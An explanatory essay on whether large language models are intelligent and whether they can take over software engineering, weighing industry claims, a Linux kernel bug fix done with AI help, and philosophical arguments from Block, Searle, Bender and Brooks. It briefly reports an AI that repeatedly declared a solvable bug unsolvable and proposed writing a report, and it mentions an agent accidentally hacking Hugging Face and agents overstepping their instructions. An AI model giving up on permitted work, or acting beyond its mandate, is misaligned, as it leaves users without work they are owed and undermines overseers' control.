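# Are large language models intelligent, and can they take over software engineering?

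## What the two sides claim, and what the words mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further with feedback on its answers and actions. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as coding agents, which read a software project's files, edit the code, run it and respond to the results. People disagree about two questions, and many treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. The first is whether LLMs are intelligent, meaning whether they understand and reason or only recombine patterns from their training text under human direction. The second is whether AI will take over software engineering, the work of designing, building and maintaining programs.

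By late 2026, "coding is solved" had become the confident side's slogan. Boris Cherny, who created the agent Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in February that "coding is largely solved". Wilson (2026), in *Coding Is Solved. Now What?*, compared the remark with a 2002 warning that automation would replace Wilson by 2004. Rachitsky (2026) used the phrase in the title of a November episode, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* Some who make the claim don't sell AI, such as ριтєя мαяχ (2026), who writes in *Coding is over. Get over it* as a software engineer at JPMorgan Chase with more than 15 years' experience, though not on the bank's behalf. *The End of Software Engineering* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that agents deliver results directly, without a software product in between. On intelligence, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is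 imminent* that OpenAI said artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived, or be imminent, with the Astra model it released on 3 September.

The usual reply is that an LLM is a tool. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and remains its top-level maintainer, wrote in July that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", in a message reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Torvalds meant it as praise, and invited developers who object to AI to copy the project and go their own way. Others call AI a tool to point out a limit. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, stresses that nobody can hold a tool accountable. Rachitsky's guest in November was Willison, whose view was much narrower than the episode's title. Willison (2026), in *Lenny’s Podcast*, saw only one of an engineer's skills "fading away", the ability to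 type out the code.

### From text prediction to a coding agent

To train a model, developers cut a very large body of text, including program code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. Although the formula contains nothing about grammar, facts or programming, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser that predicting the next word is special because a model cannot do it well without acquiring grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

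After that comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. People can do the scoring, but for code, developers can often use an automatic check such as a test suite, reference program or proof checker. Software suits this method unusually well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The model still produces one token at a time, but training now rewards success at the task as well as resemblance to existing text. Paxton (2026) points out in *What Remains of Software Engineering* that reinforcement learning needs clear objectives and well-posed problems, and Paxton thinks such problems are a minority of those that people need to solve. The method works best where there is a specification, a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough to tell a right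 program from a wrong one.

A trained model on its own only produces text. To make a coding agent, developers use a program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a request and a list of tools, and the model outputs a command, such as "open this file" or "run the tests". The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* contrasts this cycle of running code, reading errors, fixing them and running the code again with the coding tools of a couple of years earlier, which mostly completed lines that a programmer had started.

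Torvalds used an AI in this way on a bug he fixed in August 2026. *Torvalds* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the technical details. A computer with an Intel graphics card showed a black screen after every cold start. Restarting the login program cleared the fault, so the evidence disappeared when anyone tried to investigate. The AI added debugging code to the graphics driver, Torvalds booted the machine, and the AI analysed the output and added more code. This went on for 24 debugging patches and 18 boots. They found that the driver read the address where usable graphics memory ends from the hardware, then rounded it up to a multiple of 128K. The memory past the true boundary belongs to the card's compression hardware. Because of the rounding, the system treated a strip of that memory as free and stored a table of memory addresses there, which the compression hardware overwrote. The fix replaces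 a call to "round up" with a call to "round down".

In his note on the change, which Willison (2026) also reproduced, Torvalds credits the AI with "much of the grunt-work" and with the description of the fix. He also says that the AI several times called the problem unsolvable and proposed writing a report about it instead, but carried on when he pushed it.

A fix that works must still be accepted. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* describes how to use an AI to find and fix a bug. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, then write, build and verify a fix, and if the fix does not work, drop it and try another. It should then record the change with a detailed message and state what it could not test. It must never send anything itself or add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A human must review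 the code, sign it, and take full responsibility for it.

### Three senses of "intelligent"

Is a system that can do this intelligent? People who disagree are often applying different tests.

One test of general intelligence is breadth, meaning the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks a person can do. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes breadth from level of performance, and considers the early LLMs general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Contributors to *Nature* have since made their own case that it has arrived. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the cause of AGI in the 1990s, is less impressed. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster but did nothing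 Goertzel could not do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Another test of intelligence is how quickly a system picks up a new skill, and from how little experience. Mastering an unfamiliar programming language in a week demonstrates this ability in a way that twenty years of practice in one language does not. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, applies this standard when he objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and that it would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less. Cherny's claims for coding agents do not settle whether they pass this test, because the claims are strongest for work close to the training data. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, he considers coding essentially solved for projects that resemble what the models saw in training, such as those built with the common web tools React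 and TypeScript. Success on those projects could equally reflect fast learning or a great deal of practice.

The remaining test is whether the system gets its results by the right kind of inner process. On the pattern-based account, an LLM recombines regularities in its training data and does not understand or reason. A person can believe this while accepting every test score. The AI researcher Yann LeCun ties process to performance, arguing that an LLM cannot make a reliable agent without a world model, an internal representation of how things work that lets a system foresee the results of its actions. Cherny's answer, in Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview, was that current LLMs already show planning and reasoning, and that LeCun should come and try the product. His answer is relevant to whether the agents are reliable, but it leaves open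 what goes on inside them, which may be quite unlike what goes on in people. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in LLMs.

Consciousness is a different question, although Agüera y Arcas finds that many people who say "AGI" now have it in mind.

### Three senses of "solving software engineering"

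The slogan also has more than one meaning. In its weakest sense, it is about turning a clear description of a change into code that runs. The two sides are close on this point. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Cherny had submitted 22 proposed changes one day and 27 the day before, and that Claude had written every line. Mastykarz, who compares LLMs in software to word processors in journalism, concedes that people who call coding solved are "increasingly right" if they mean well-specified problems.

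A stronger claim is that agents can finish assigned tasks unattended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant this when he forecast that AI would soon handle software engineering from start to finish. By August Cherny was describing agents that run for days, weeks or even months, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a write-up of a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. These agents are given a goal, some constraints, a standard for completion and a way to test their own work. By that account, coding was close to solved for most development tasks.

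Cherny has acknowledged that an AI that can run for weeks may still need people. In February he doubted that anyone could yet be "totally hands-off", because somebody had to make sure that the program was correct and safe (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). By June, other copies of Claude were writing most of the instructions that Claude Code received, and teams of them were reviewing its changes, though a human still approved them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). Cherny said those reviews caught "pretty much every bug", and Lichtenberg notes that "pretty much" is an important qualification.

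The strongest sense covers the engineer's whole job. Willison includes knowing what is possible and what is worth building, weighing trade-offs, and making the result fast and secure. MIT's *Can AI really code?* describes code completion as the easy part and "everything else" as the hard part. Paxton divides the work into execution, judgement (which problems deserve solving, and how to frame them) and taste (what counts as good). Paxton expects agents to take over execution completely, but to need help with judgement and struggle with taste.

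Cherny predicts that the job title "software engineer" will give way to "builder", and that the builder will talk to users and work out what to make. Cherny and Willison therefore describe much the same division of labour, although they take opposite sides. They disagree about who can do the human share. Cherny told Rachitsky that engineers still have to understand the underlying principles but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". Willison credits engineering skill for being able to work so fast with agents, and has trouble imagining a non-specialist producing software good enough for other people to use.

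### Why an agent may need steering

Steering is anything people do to direct an agent, including setting the goal, supplying context, correcting it midway, and accepting or rejecting the result. People who call LLMs mere tools often cite the need for steering as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on why LLMs need steering, and there are at least four possible reasons.

The agent may lack the ability to find or repair the fault, so a person has to supply the missing step. Torvalds's AI seemed to lack ability in this way when it kept abandoning a problem that had a solution, but Torvalds describes supplying persistence, and attributed the shortfall to training by people "not quite as stubborn". The need for checking is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, distrusts both LLM and human code. Rašić argues that programmers have surrounded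 themselves with type checkers, code analysers and tests because they make so many mistakes, and that anyone who reads 2,000 lines of code in an afternoon will almost certainly miss something. If needing checks proved a lack of intelligence, human programmers would lack it too. A fairer sign of missing ability would be an agent needing more correction than a competent person would on the same task.

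Or the agent may lack information about what its user wants. If the user asks it to add a button to a web page, it may not know who should be able to press the button or what should happen if the action fails halfway. A manager may know the answers, or nobody may have decided yet. Even a gifted new employee would have to ask.

Sometimes the agent has both the skill and the information, and people still direct it because someone must be accountable for the result. The kernel's rule on signing applies to every patch regardless of quality, so a better model would not remove that requirement unless the maintainers changed the rule.

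Finally, an agent may do more than anyone asked. Greater skill does not prevent this, and it may increase the damage. Willison's index to the November podcast has an entry for "OpenAI accidentally hacking Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. The usual precaution is to make the agent request permission before it acts, but people get tired of clicking "approve". In the interview Huxiu summarised, Cherny said that Claude Code can now have a second copy of Claude check each action instead, and that in tests this was safer than approval by a tired human.

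Only the lack of ability bears directly on intelligence, which casts doubt on two common inferences. One is that LLMs are not intelligent, so they will always need steering. Anyone who argues this must name something an agent cannot do because it lacks intelligence, and explain why neither more training nor automatic checks could compensate. A system that only recombines patterns might still finish a job unattended if a good set of tests caught its errors. The opposite inference is that LLMs are intelligent, so they can replace engineers. This follows only if ability is all an engineer contributes. An agent could pass any test of breadth or learning and still not know what the customer wants or not be allowed to sign for the code.

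## Philosophical arguments about whether the models are intelligent

The best-known argument that LLMs already have general intelligence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a short comment piece published in *Nature* that February. Its subtitle called the evidence clear. Two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, wrote the piece with Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen, a linguist. Most of the arguing came afterwards, in a letter to the journal and on philosophers' blogs.

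### The argument from behaviour

The authors start from an informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each area. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. They also do not require a humanlike way of thinking or abilities beyond those of people.

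Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. The same kind of evidence should count for artificial systems.
3. Current LLMs behave, across many areas, in ways comparable to people who have general intelligence.
4. The best explanation of that behaviour is that LLMs have general intelligence too.
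5. Therefore current LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for step 3 into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to find out whether judges in a typed conversation can tell a machine from a person. In March 2025, another group at UC San Diego reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third.

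A critic can accept all of that and still reject the conclusion. Step 2 fails if machines differ from people in a way that changes what their behaviour is evidence of. Step 4 fails if something other than intelligence explains the behaviour better.

### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Programmers would write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in the machine. Each time a judge typed a sentence, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and print the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's because people had composed them in advance, but the machine would only be searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

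The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this example to argue against the *Nature* article in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that a big enough table could handle any task done through a keyboard, and that nobody would call the table intelligent, only its programmers.

An old answer is that no such table could exist. Suppose a speaker has ten sensible choices for each next word. After 100 words there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An LLM with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits into two terabytes, so it must work out most of its answers from something far more compact than a list of them. Some researchers consider this compactness itself a sign of intelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, one of them calls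 compression "basically the history of science", since a theory replaces a long list of observations with a short model that reproduces them.

Maudlin thinks the answer misses the point. In his view, the table shows that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how large such a system has to be. He thinks LLMs prove that it can be much smaller than the universe.

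Maudlin is right about the definition. If general intelligence is only the ability to do the tasks, the table has it, whether or not anyone could build it. But Chen and colleagues can give up the definition and keep step 4, because that step is about the best explanation of what real machines do, and a machine that cannot exist can't explain that. Maudlin's remark about LLMs doesn't help his case either, because it assumes that they are unintelligent, which is in dispute. The calculation rules out a pure table, but not systems that store some answers and produce the rest with shallow rules. To find out how far an LLM resembles such a system, researchers have to test it on unfamiliar problems or examine its workings.

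Maudlin's second argument does not depend on the table. A shopper can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery were grown on a tree. If the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, Maudlin argues, the fact that a large team of engineers built an LLM, and that it never grew up or went to school, is relevant to judging whether it is intelligent. Maudlin considers this ordinary reasoning from all the evidence, not a bias in favour of humans.

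How strongly a behaviour B supports intelligence I depends on the ratio P(B | I) / P(B | not I). An unaided person is very unlikely to write a good essay on Kant without intelligence, so P(B | not I) is tiny. It is larger for a system trained to reproduce human writing, because imitation could yield the same essay. The essay is therefore weaker evidence that the system is intelligent. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan similarly warn that a machine that passes the bar exam may lack the other abilities that a person who passed it would have.

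The ratio also varies with the task. Imitation helps a lot in writing an essay on a much-discussed subject. It helps less in tracing a fault like the one Torvalds and his AI found in a graphics driver, where the decisive information came from debugging output that did not exist until they produced it. Maudlin says that no output, however good, would persuade him by itself, but his argument supports the milder conclusion that we should discount the evidence heavily for some tasks and lightly for others.

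### Whether a known mechanism is explanation enough

*Nature* later printed a reply based on the same difference in origin. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues compare people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that only people are a black box, since nobody yet fully understands how the brain produces thought, and that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. In Vannacci's view, this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them as well. To establish artificial general intelligence, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

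No machine could meet that standard, because its mechanism produces everything it does. By the same reasoning, people would turn out not to be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the firing of cells. Explanations by mechanism and by intelligence can both be true, just as a chess program makes its moves because of its circuits and also because it searched for a winning line.

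The word "known" is also questionable. Developers trained the model to predict tokens, but knowing the task is not enough to tell us what procedure the model learned to do it well. Bergen told Johnson that even the people who build LLMs cannot explain why they work so well. Researchers are trying to find the procedure by studying the models' inner representations, and their findings could support either side.

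### Symbols and meaning

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the most famous argument that a computer program cannot understand anything. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules, copies out other shapes, and passes back answers that Chinese readers find perfect. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer does what the man does, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

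The usual response is that the man is only part of the room, and the whole room, including the rule book, may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the response say that the man's brain would then be running a second system that does. The dispute has lasted more than four decades, and examining the answers can't settle it, because Searle stipulated that they are perfect.

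The *Nature* article does not address Searle's Chinese Room argument, which annoyed several readers. Ali Hasan points out on Daily Nous that the article's view of world models conflicts with that argument. On the article's account, a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. The man with the rule book in Searle's thought experiment could make such predictions correctly without knowing what any of them were about.

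The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a similar story in 2020, but their impostor eventually gets something wrong. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

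Today's LLMs can produce advice about bears because the internet is full of it, whereas the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, so their ability doesn't refute the argument. A better reply is that developers no longer train models on the form of language alone. Contributors to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another philosophy blog's discussion of the *Nature* article, pointed to reinforcement learning and to models that process images and sound.

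The reply is even stronger for programming, and Bender and Koller anticipated it. They considered a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, and granted that unit tests, which pair a piece of code with its correct result, could give a suitably equipped learner part of the missing connection to meaning. A coding agent has much more than that, because most program code is about the behaviour of a computer, which the agent can observe directly. For words in a request such as "customer" or "refund", the agent is still in the octopus's position, because it can't observe what they refer to.

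Bender still holds that people attach meaning to words and machines do not. She said so in *Undark* magazine, which published interviews with five experts in September 2026 on whether AI can match human intelligence. Downes (2026) reports in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* that most of the five considered human and machine intelligence fundamentally different but could not explain what makes them different. Downes suspects that they don't know, since nobody can say how people attach meaning to words either. He himself thinks the two are fundamentally the same and differ only in limited ways that come from what each is made of.

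### Parrots and new problems

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The phrase became the best-known name for the pattern-based account. Chen and colleagues answer that a parrot should fail on truly new problems, but that LLMs solve some of them.

Critics of LLMs often distinguish interpolation (filling in between known examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them). One contributor to Leiter Reports argued that LLMs can only interpolate. The contributor said they could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Webern, because the training data includes both, but could not come up with "Eleanor Rigby" or an original proof. AI systems have since proved results that were open problems, which counts against the claim about proofs.

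Another contributor, who has written a book on the subject, doubts that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation can support the objection that LLMs only interpolate. The distinction is clear when each example has one measurement, because a new value either lies between the smallest and largest seen so far or doesn't. But if 10,000 independent measurements describe each of 1,000 training examples, a new example falls within the known range on any one measurement with probability 999/1001, or about 99.8%. It does so on all 10,000 with probability (999/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. By that standard, almost every new input calls for extrapolation. Measurements of real text are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but nobody can test the objection without a better definition of "new". A third contributor, who is sympathetic to the parrot argument, thinks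 that LLMs do only interpolate, but that this seldom matters because most of what people do, even in science, is also interpolation.

The blog's owner, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, describes a more concrete limit. Law professors have found that LLMs decide cases the way law students do, not the way judges do. Leiter thinks this is because judges sometimes decide on grounds of economic policy or political preference but write opinions that mention only facts and legal doctrine, so a model trained on the opinions never learns the real reasons. One reader asked whether this shows low intelligence or just ignorance. Ignorance seems the better word, since a brilliant student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. A model with more reasoning power would still have this limit because it would lack the same information.

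### Bodies, errors and slow learning

Some critics hold that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would consider an alien who talked to them by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking remained intelligent although he interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse anyone who includes movement of bias in favour of humans. Will Conner added that Hawking had a body, and that most critics care about a body only because they think a general intelligence has to act on its surroundings and adjust to the results. That requirement counts against a chatbot that answers from memory. A coding agent partly meets it, although its surroundings are much narrower than a child's.

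LLMs also make false statements with complete confidence. The authors answer that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi objects that the errors have different causes and look different, because an LLM picks the wrong statistical association and so makes mistakes that no person would. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* sensibly argues that strange errors do not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor do excellent results on one type of task prove that it has broad ability.

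The last objection in this group is that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs a vast number. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. The comparison is fair if intelligence means the level and breadth of what a system can do. It fails by Bach's standard, which is the speed of learning something new, because the faster learner is then more intelligent. It also assumes that the game stays the same, since the two masters would soon stop being equal if the rules of chess changed.

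### Agency

Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets a task. They deny that this matters to whether LLMs are intelligent. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, an ancient Greek priestess, whom they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

One contributor to Leiter Reports argued in detail that the models are not intelligent. On this view, a response is intelligent only in relation to some goal, and if the user supplies the goal, as with a pocket calculator, the user also supplies the intelligence. General intelligence has to cope with new and open-ended situations in which nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system must be able to work out for itself what is worth doing. An LLM can't, so it is only a very versatile instrument. The Oracle is a bad example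 on this view, because the Greeks believed that a god with purposes of his own spoke through her and that she chose to wait for questions.

The contributor who had questioned interpolation replied that models plan ahead, set themselves subgoals, drop the ones that fail and return to earlier ones. This contributor thought the absence of larger goals was "probably more like a product choice". Companies want predictable products, and an agent that developed its own aims while customers were using it would be a serious safety risk. Researchers such as Cédric Colas have built experimental agents that invent their own goals.

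The objection that LLMs don't choose their own goals sets too strict a standard for intelligence. An engineer needs general intelligence to solve an unfamiliar problem even when her manager assigned it. But whether or not they count as intelligent, LLMs as companies now sell them choose means and subgoals, while someone else supplies the purpose. Cases where agents overstep their instructions don't change this much, because going too far with a task is different from judging which task is worth starting.

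### One intelligence, several or none

The arguments so far assume that intelligence is a single thing that a system might have. Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that the *Nature* article openly assumes that humans have general intelligence and sets aside the view that nobody does. In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities. On that view, large language models are intelligent in one sense but not in another.

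The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, holds that there is no single general intelligence. In a lecture at Berkeley she distinguished three intelligences: exploiting what one already knows to reach a goal; exploring how the world works, as young children do; and empowering others to develop their own abilities. According to UC Berkeley News (2026), Gopnik thinks that a system with humanlike intelligence would have to grow and change over time in the care of other intelligent beings. She compares present AI to the folk tale of stone soup, which the Templeton Foundation retells. In the tale, travellers claim to make soup from stones alone, but it turns out well because the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken. The villagers correspond to the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers.

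Bender's most recent argument is about the broader term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The proposal used the term to tie together a mixed set of research problems and attract money. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match photographs of faces, recommend products and generate text. Bender says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that the shared name makes them seem like a single technology that learns flexibly.

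This is a good reason not to credit an LLM with the achievements of a protein model, but it doesn't refute the claim in *Nature*, which was specifically about LLMs. The same LLM can translate a letter, prove a theorem and repair a program, so its breadth doesn't come from grouping different systems under one name. Bender also asks anyone who uses the term to define it, and Chen and colleagues did at least give a definition.

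Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues (2025) propose a different description in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*. They argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes many facts about demand and production costs. It loses detail, but buyers can act on it without knowing those facts. On this account, an LLM similarly summarizes a huge body of writing and lets people rearrange and transform it, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), another of the four, describes LLMs as more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

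Farrell and colleagues argue that LLMs lack the abilities that make people agents. People perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They said in March 2025 that simply making LLMs bigger would not supply these abilities. Developers have since done more than make them bigger. A coding agent acts on a project, gets an unexpected result, and revises its idea of what is wrong, which covers a fair part of that list. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, acknowledges that agents that build software make the critic's job harder. *Coding Agents for Philosophers*, a newsletter, says more bluntly that chatbots alone stopped being a good guide to the models' progress some time ago, and urges anyone who writes about AI to try an agent.

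Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi nevertheless stood by the main claim in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Because their objection is to "self-motivated", they can accept everything that coding agents do and still be right about where the motives come from.

### What each objection would mean for software work

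Even if Searle is right, his argument gives no reason to think programmers' jobs are safe. If the man in the room worked in Python instead of Chinese, he would write perfect programs without understanding them, and customers pay for programs that work. Block's table and Vannacci's letter give no such reason either, because neither puts a limit on what a machine can produce. A modest practical consequence of Bender's complaint about the term "artificial intelligence" is that forecasts about software should rest on tests of particular coding systems, not on another program's results with proteins.

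The octopus and parrot arguments make predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. If an LLM only recombines what it has read, its work should get worse as a task moves away from the training data, for example from popular web tools to a company's private programming language. The drop should be steepest where the agent cannot run the code. The complaint about slow learning leads to the same prediction, and so does the cultural-technology view, since Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations.

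Even if language models are only a technology like print, they may still threaten jobs. Farrell and colleagues write that earlier technologies of this kind displaced whole categories of workers, including clerks, typists and the people employed as "computers" to do calculations by hand. They consider it an obvious worry that the same will happen to today's knowledge workers.

Leiter's point about judges applies directly to software engineers. Much of what an engineer needs to know about an old program is not in the code or its documentation. For example, a billing system may have an odd rule because one large customer insisted on it. An agent that knows only the text may remove the rule while cleaning up the code. Companies will need people who know the reason until someone writes it down or the agent learns to ask. The point about bodies matters more for a program that runs a hospital ward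 or a warehouse than for one that interacts only with a computer. If an agent's mistakes really are unlike a person's and come without warning, reviewers cannot rely on the habits they formed by checking colleagues' work.

The agency objection is harder to set aside, because deciding what is worth building is part of software engineering. If the objection is right, an agent could write any program people described and still be unable to judge which one they should want, however good it became at coding. That leaves work for a person, but one person might supply the purpose for a hundred agents, and that person need not be a software engineer. A user can ask for a button, a whole product, or fewer cancelled subscriptions, and the broader the request, the more subgoals the agent chooses. If agents lack their own goals because companies chose to build them that way, as the contributor to Leiter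 Reports believes, a company could also decide to sell agents that look for worthwhile projects by themselves.

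## Arguments from the nature of software work

Long before LLMs, experienced programmers argued that writing code was the easy part of their job. If they were right, companies would still need engineers however well a machine wrote code, and it might hardly matter whether the machine was intelligent. One way to test such arguments is to replace the AI with an imaginary human contractor who is brilliant, knows every programming language and types as fast as a computer, but started at the company this morning. An argument that also applies to the contractor doesn't rest on a weakness of LLMs and will still hold as models improve, while one that doesn't apply may soon be out of date.

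Most people who make these arguments are software engineers, which is a reason for some caution. *Let's talk about LLMs*, a programmer's essay, complains that much of the discussion comes from people who expect LLMs to take over every job except their own.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

The classic argument comes from *No Silver Bullet* (1986), in which Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity within a decade. He divided the difficulties of making software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools used to write it, such as clumsy programming languages and slow computers. Essential difficulties come from the software itself, because someone has to work out what data it must hold, how its parts relate and what it should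 do in each case. A payroll program, for example, has to follow the tax law and the bank's file format whatever language it is written in.

Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part is hard. Large programs have few repeated parts and an enormous number of possible states. They have to fit institutions and other programs that different people designed with no common logic. Users and laws keep changing, so the programs must change too. Nobody can draw a program the way an architect draws a floor plan, because its structure consists of several overlapping networks.

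Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, for example, spared programmers from dealing with the machine's registers and individual bits, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks expected less from later languages because fewer of these difficulties remained. He expected little from AI for the same reason, writing that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it."

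He also quoted the computer scientist David Parnas on "automatic programming", which means generating a program from a statement of the problem. People had been looking forward to it for almost 40 years. Parnas called the term "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Brooks took him to mean that the user usually has to specify the method of solution, not just the problem. Sorting was one of the exceptions, because a few parameters describe the problem and explicit rules select a known method. Brooks found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software.

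Someone who gives an agent detailed instructions in English is arguably still doing what Parnas described. But a user can now state a problem and leave most of the method to the agent, as Torvalds did when he asked an AI to find out why a screen stayed black. Brooks was wrong about how far automatic programming could go, but his point about deciding what to say still holds, because Torvalds already knew he wanted a working screen.

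Brooks did expect one large benefit from the AI of his day, which was to give inexperienced programmers access to the accumulated wisdom of the best ones. Paxton observed the reverse in November 2026, writing that the gap between good and poor software engineers had never seemed bigger. This fits Brooks's main argument, because if agents make writing code easy for everyone, differences in judgement will account for more of the difference in results.

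### How much faster code speeds up the whole job

Brooks's prediction depended on a proportion. Suppose a share p of the work is of the kind that a tool can speed up, and the tool makes it s times faster. The other work takes as long as before, so the total time falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Dubach (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI coding tools. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a job and a tool makes it 10 times as fast, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, which makes it about 1.37 times as fast. Even if code appeared instantly, the job would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. To make the whole job ten times as fast, writing code would have to take at least 90% of the original time, and more than that if code didn't appear instantly.

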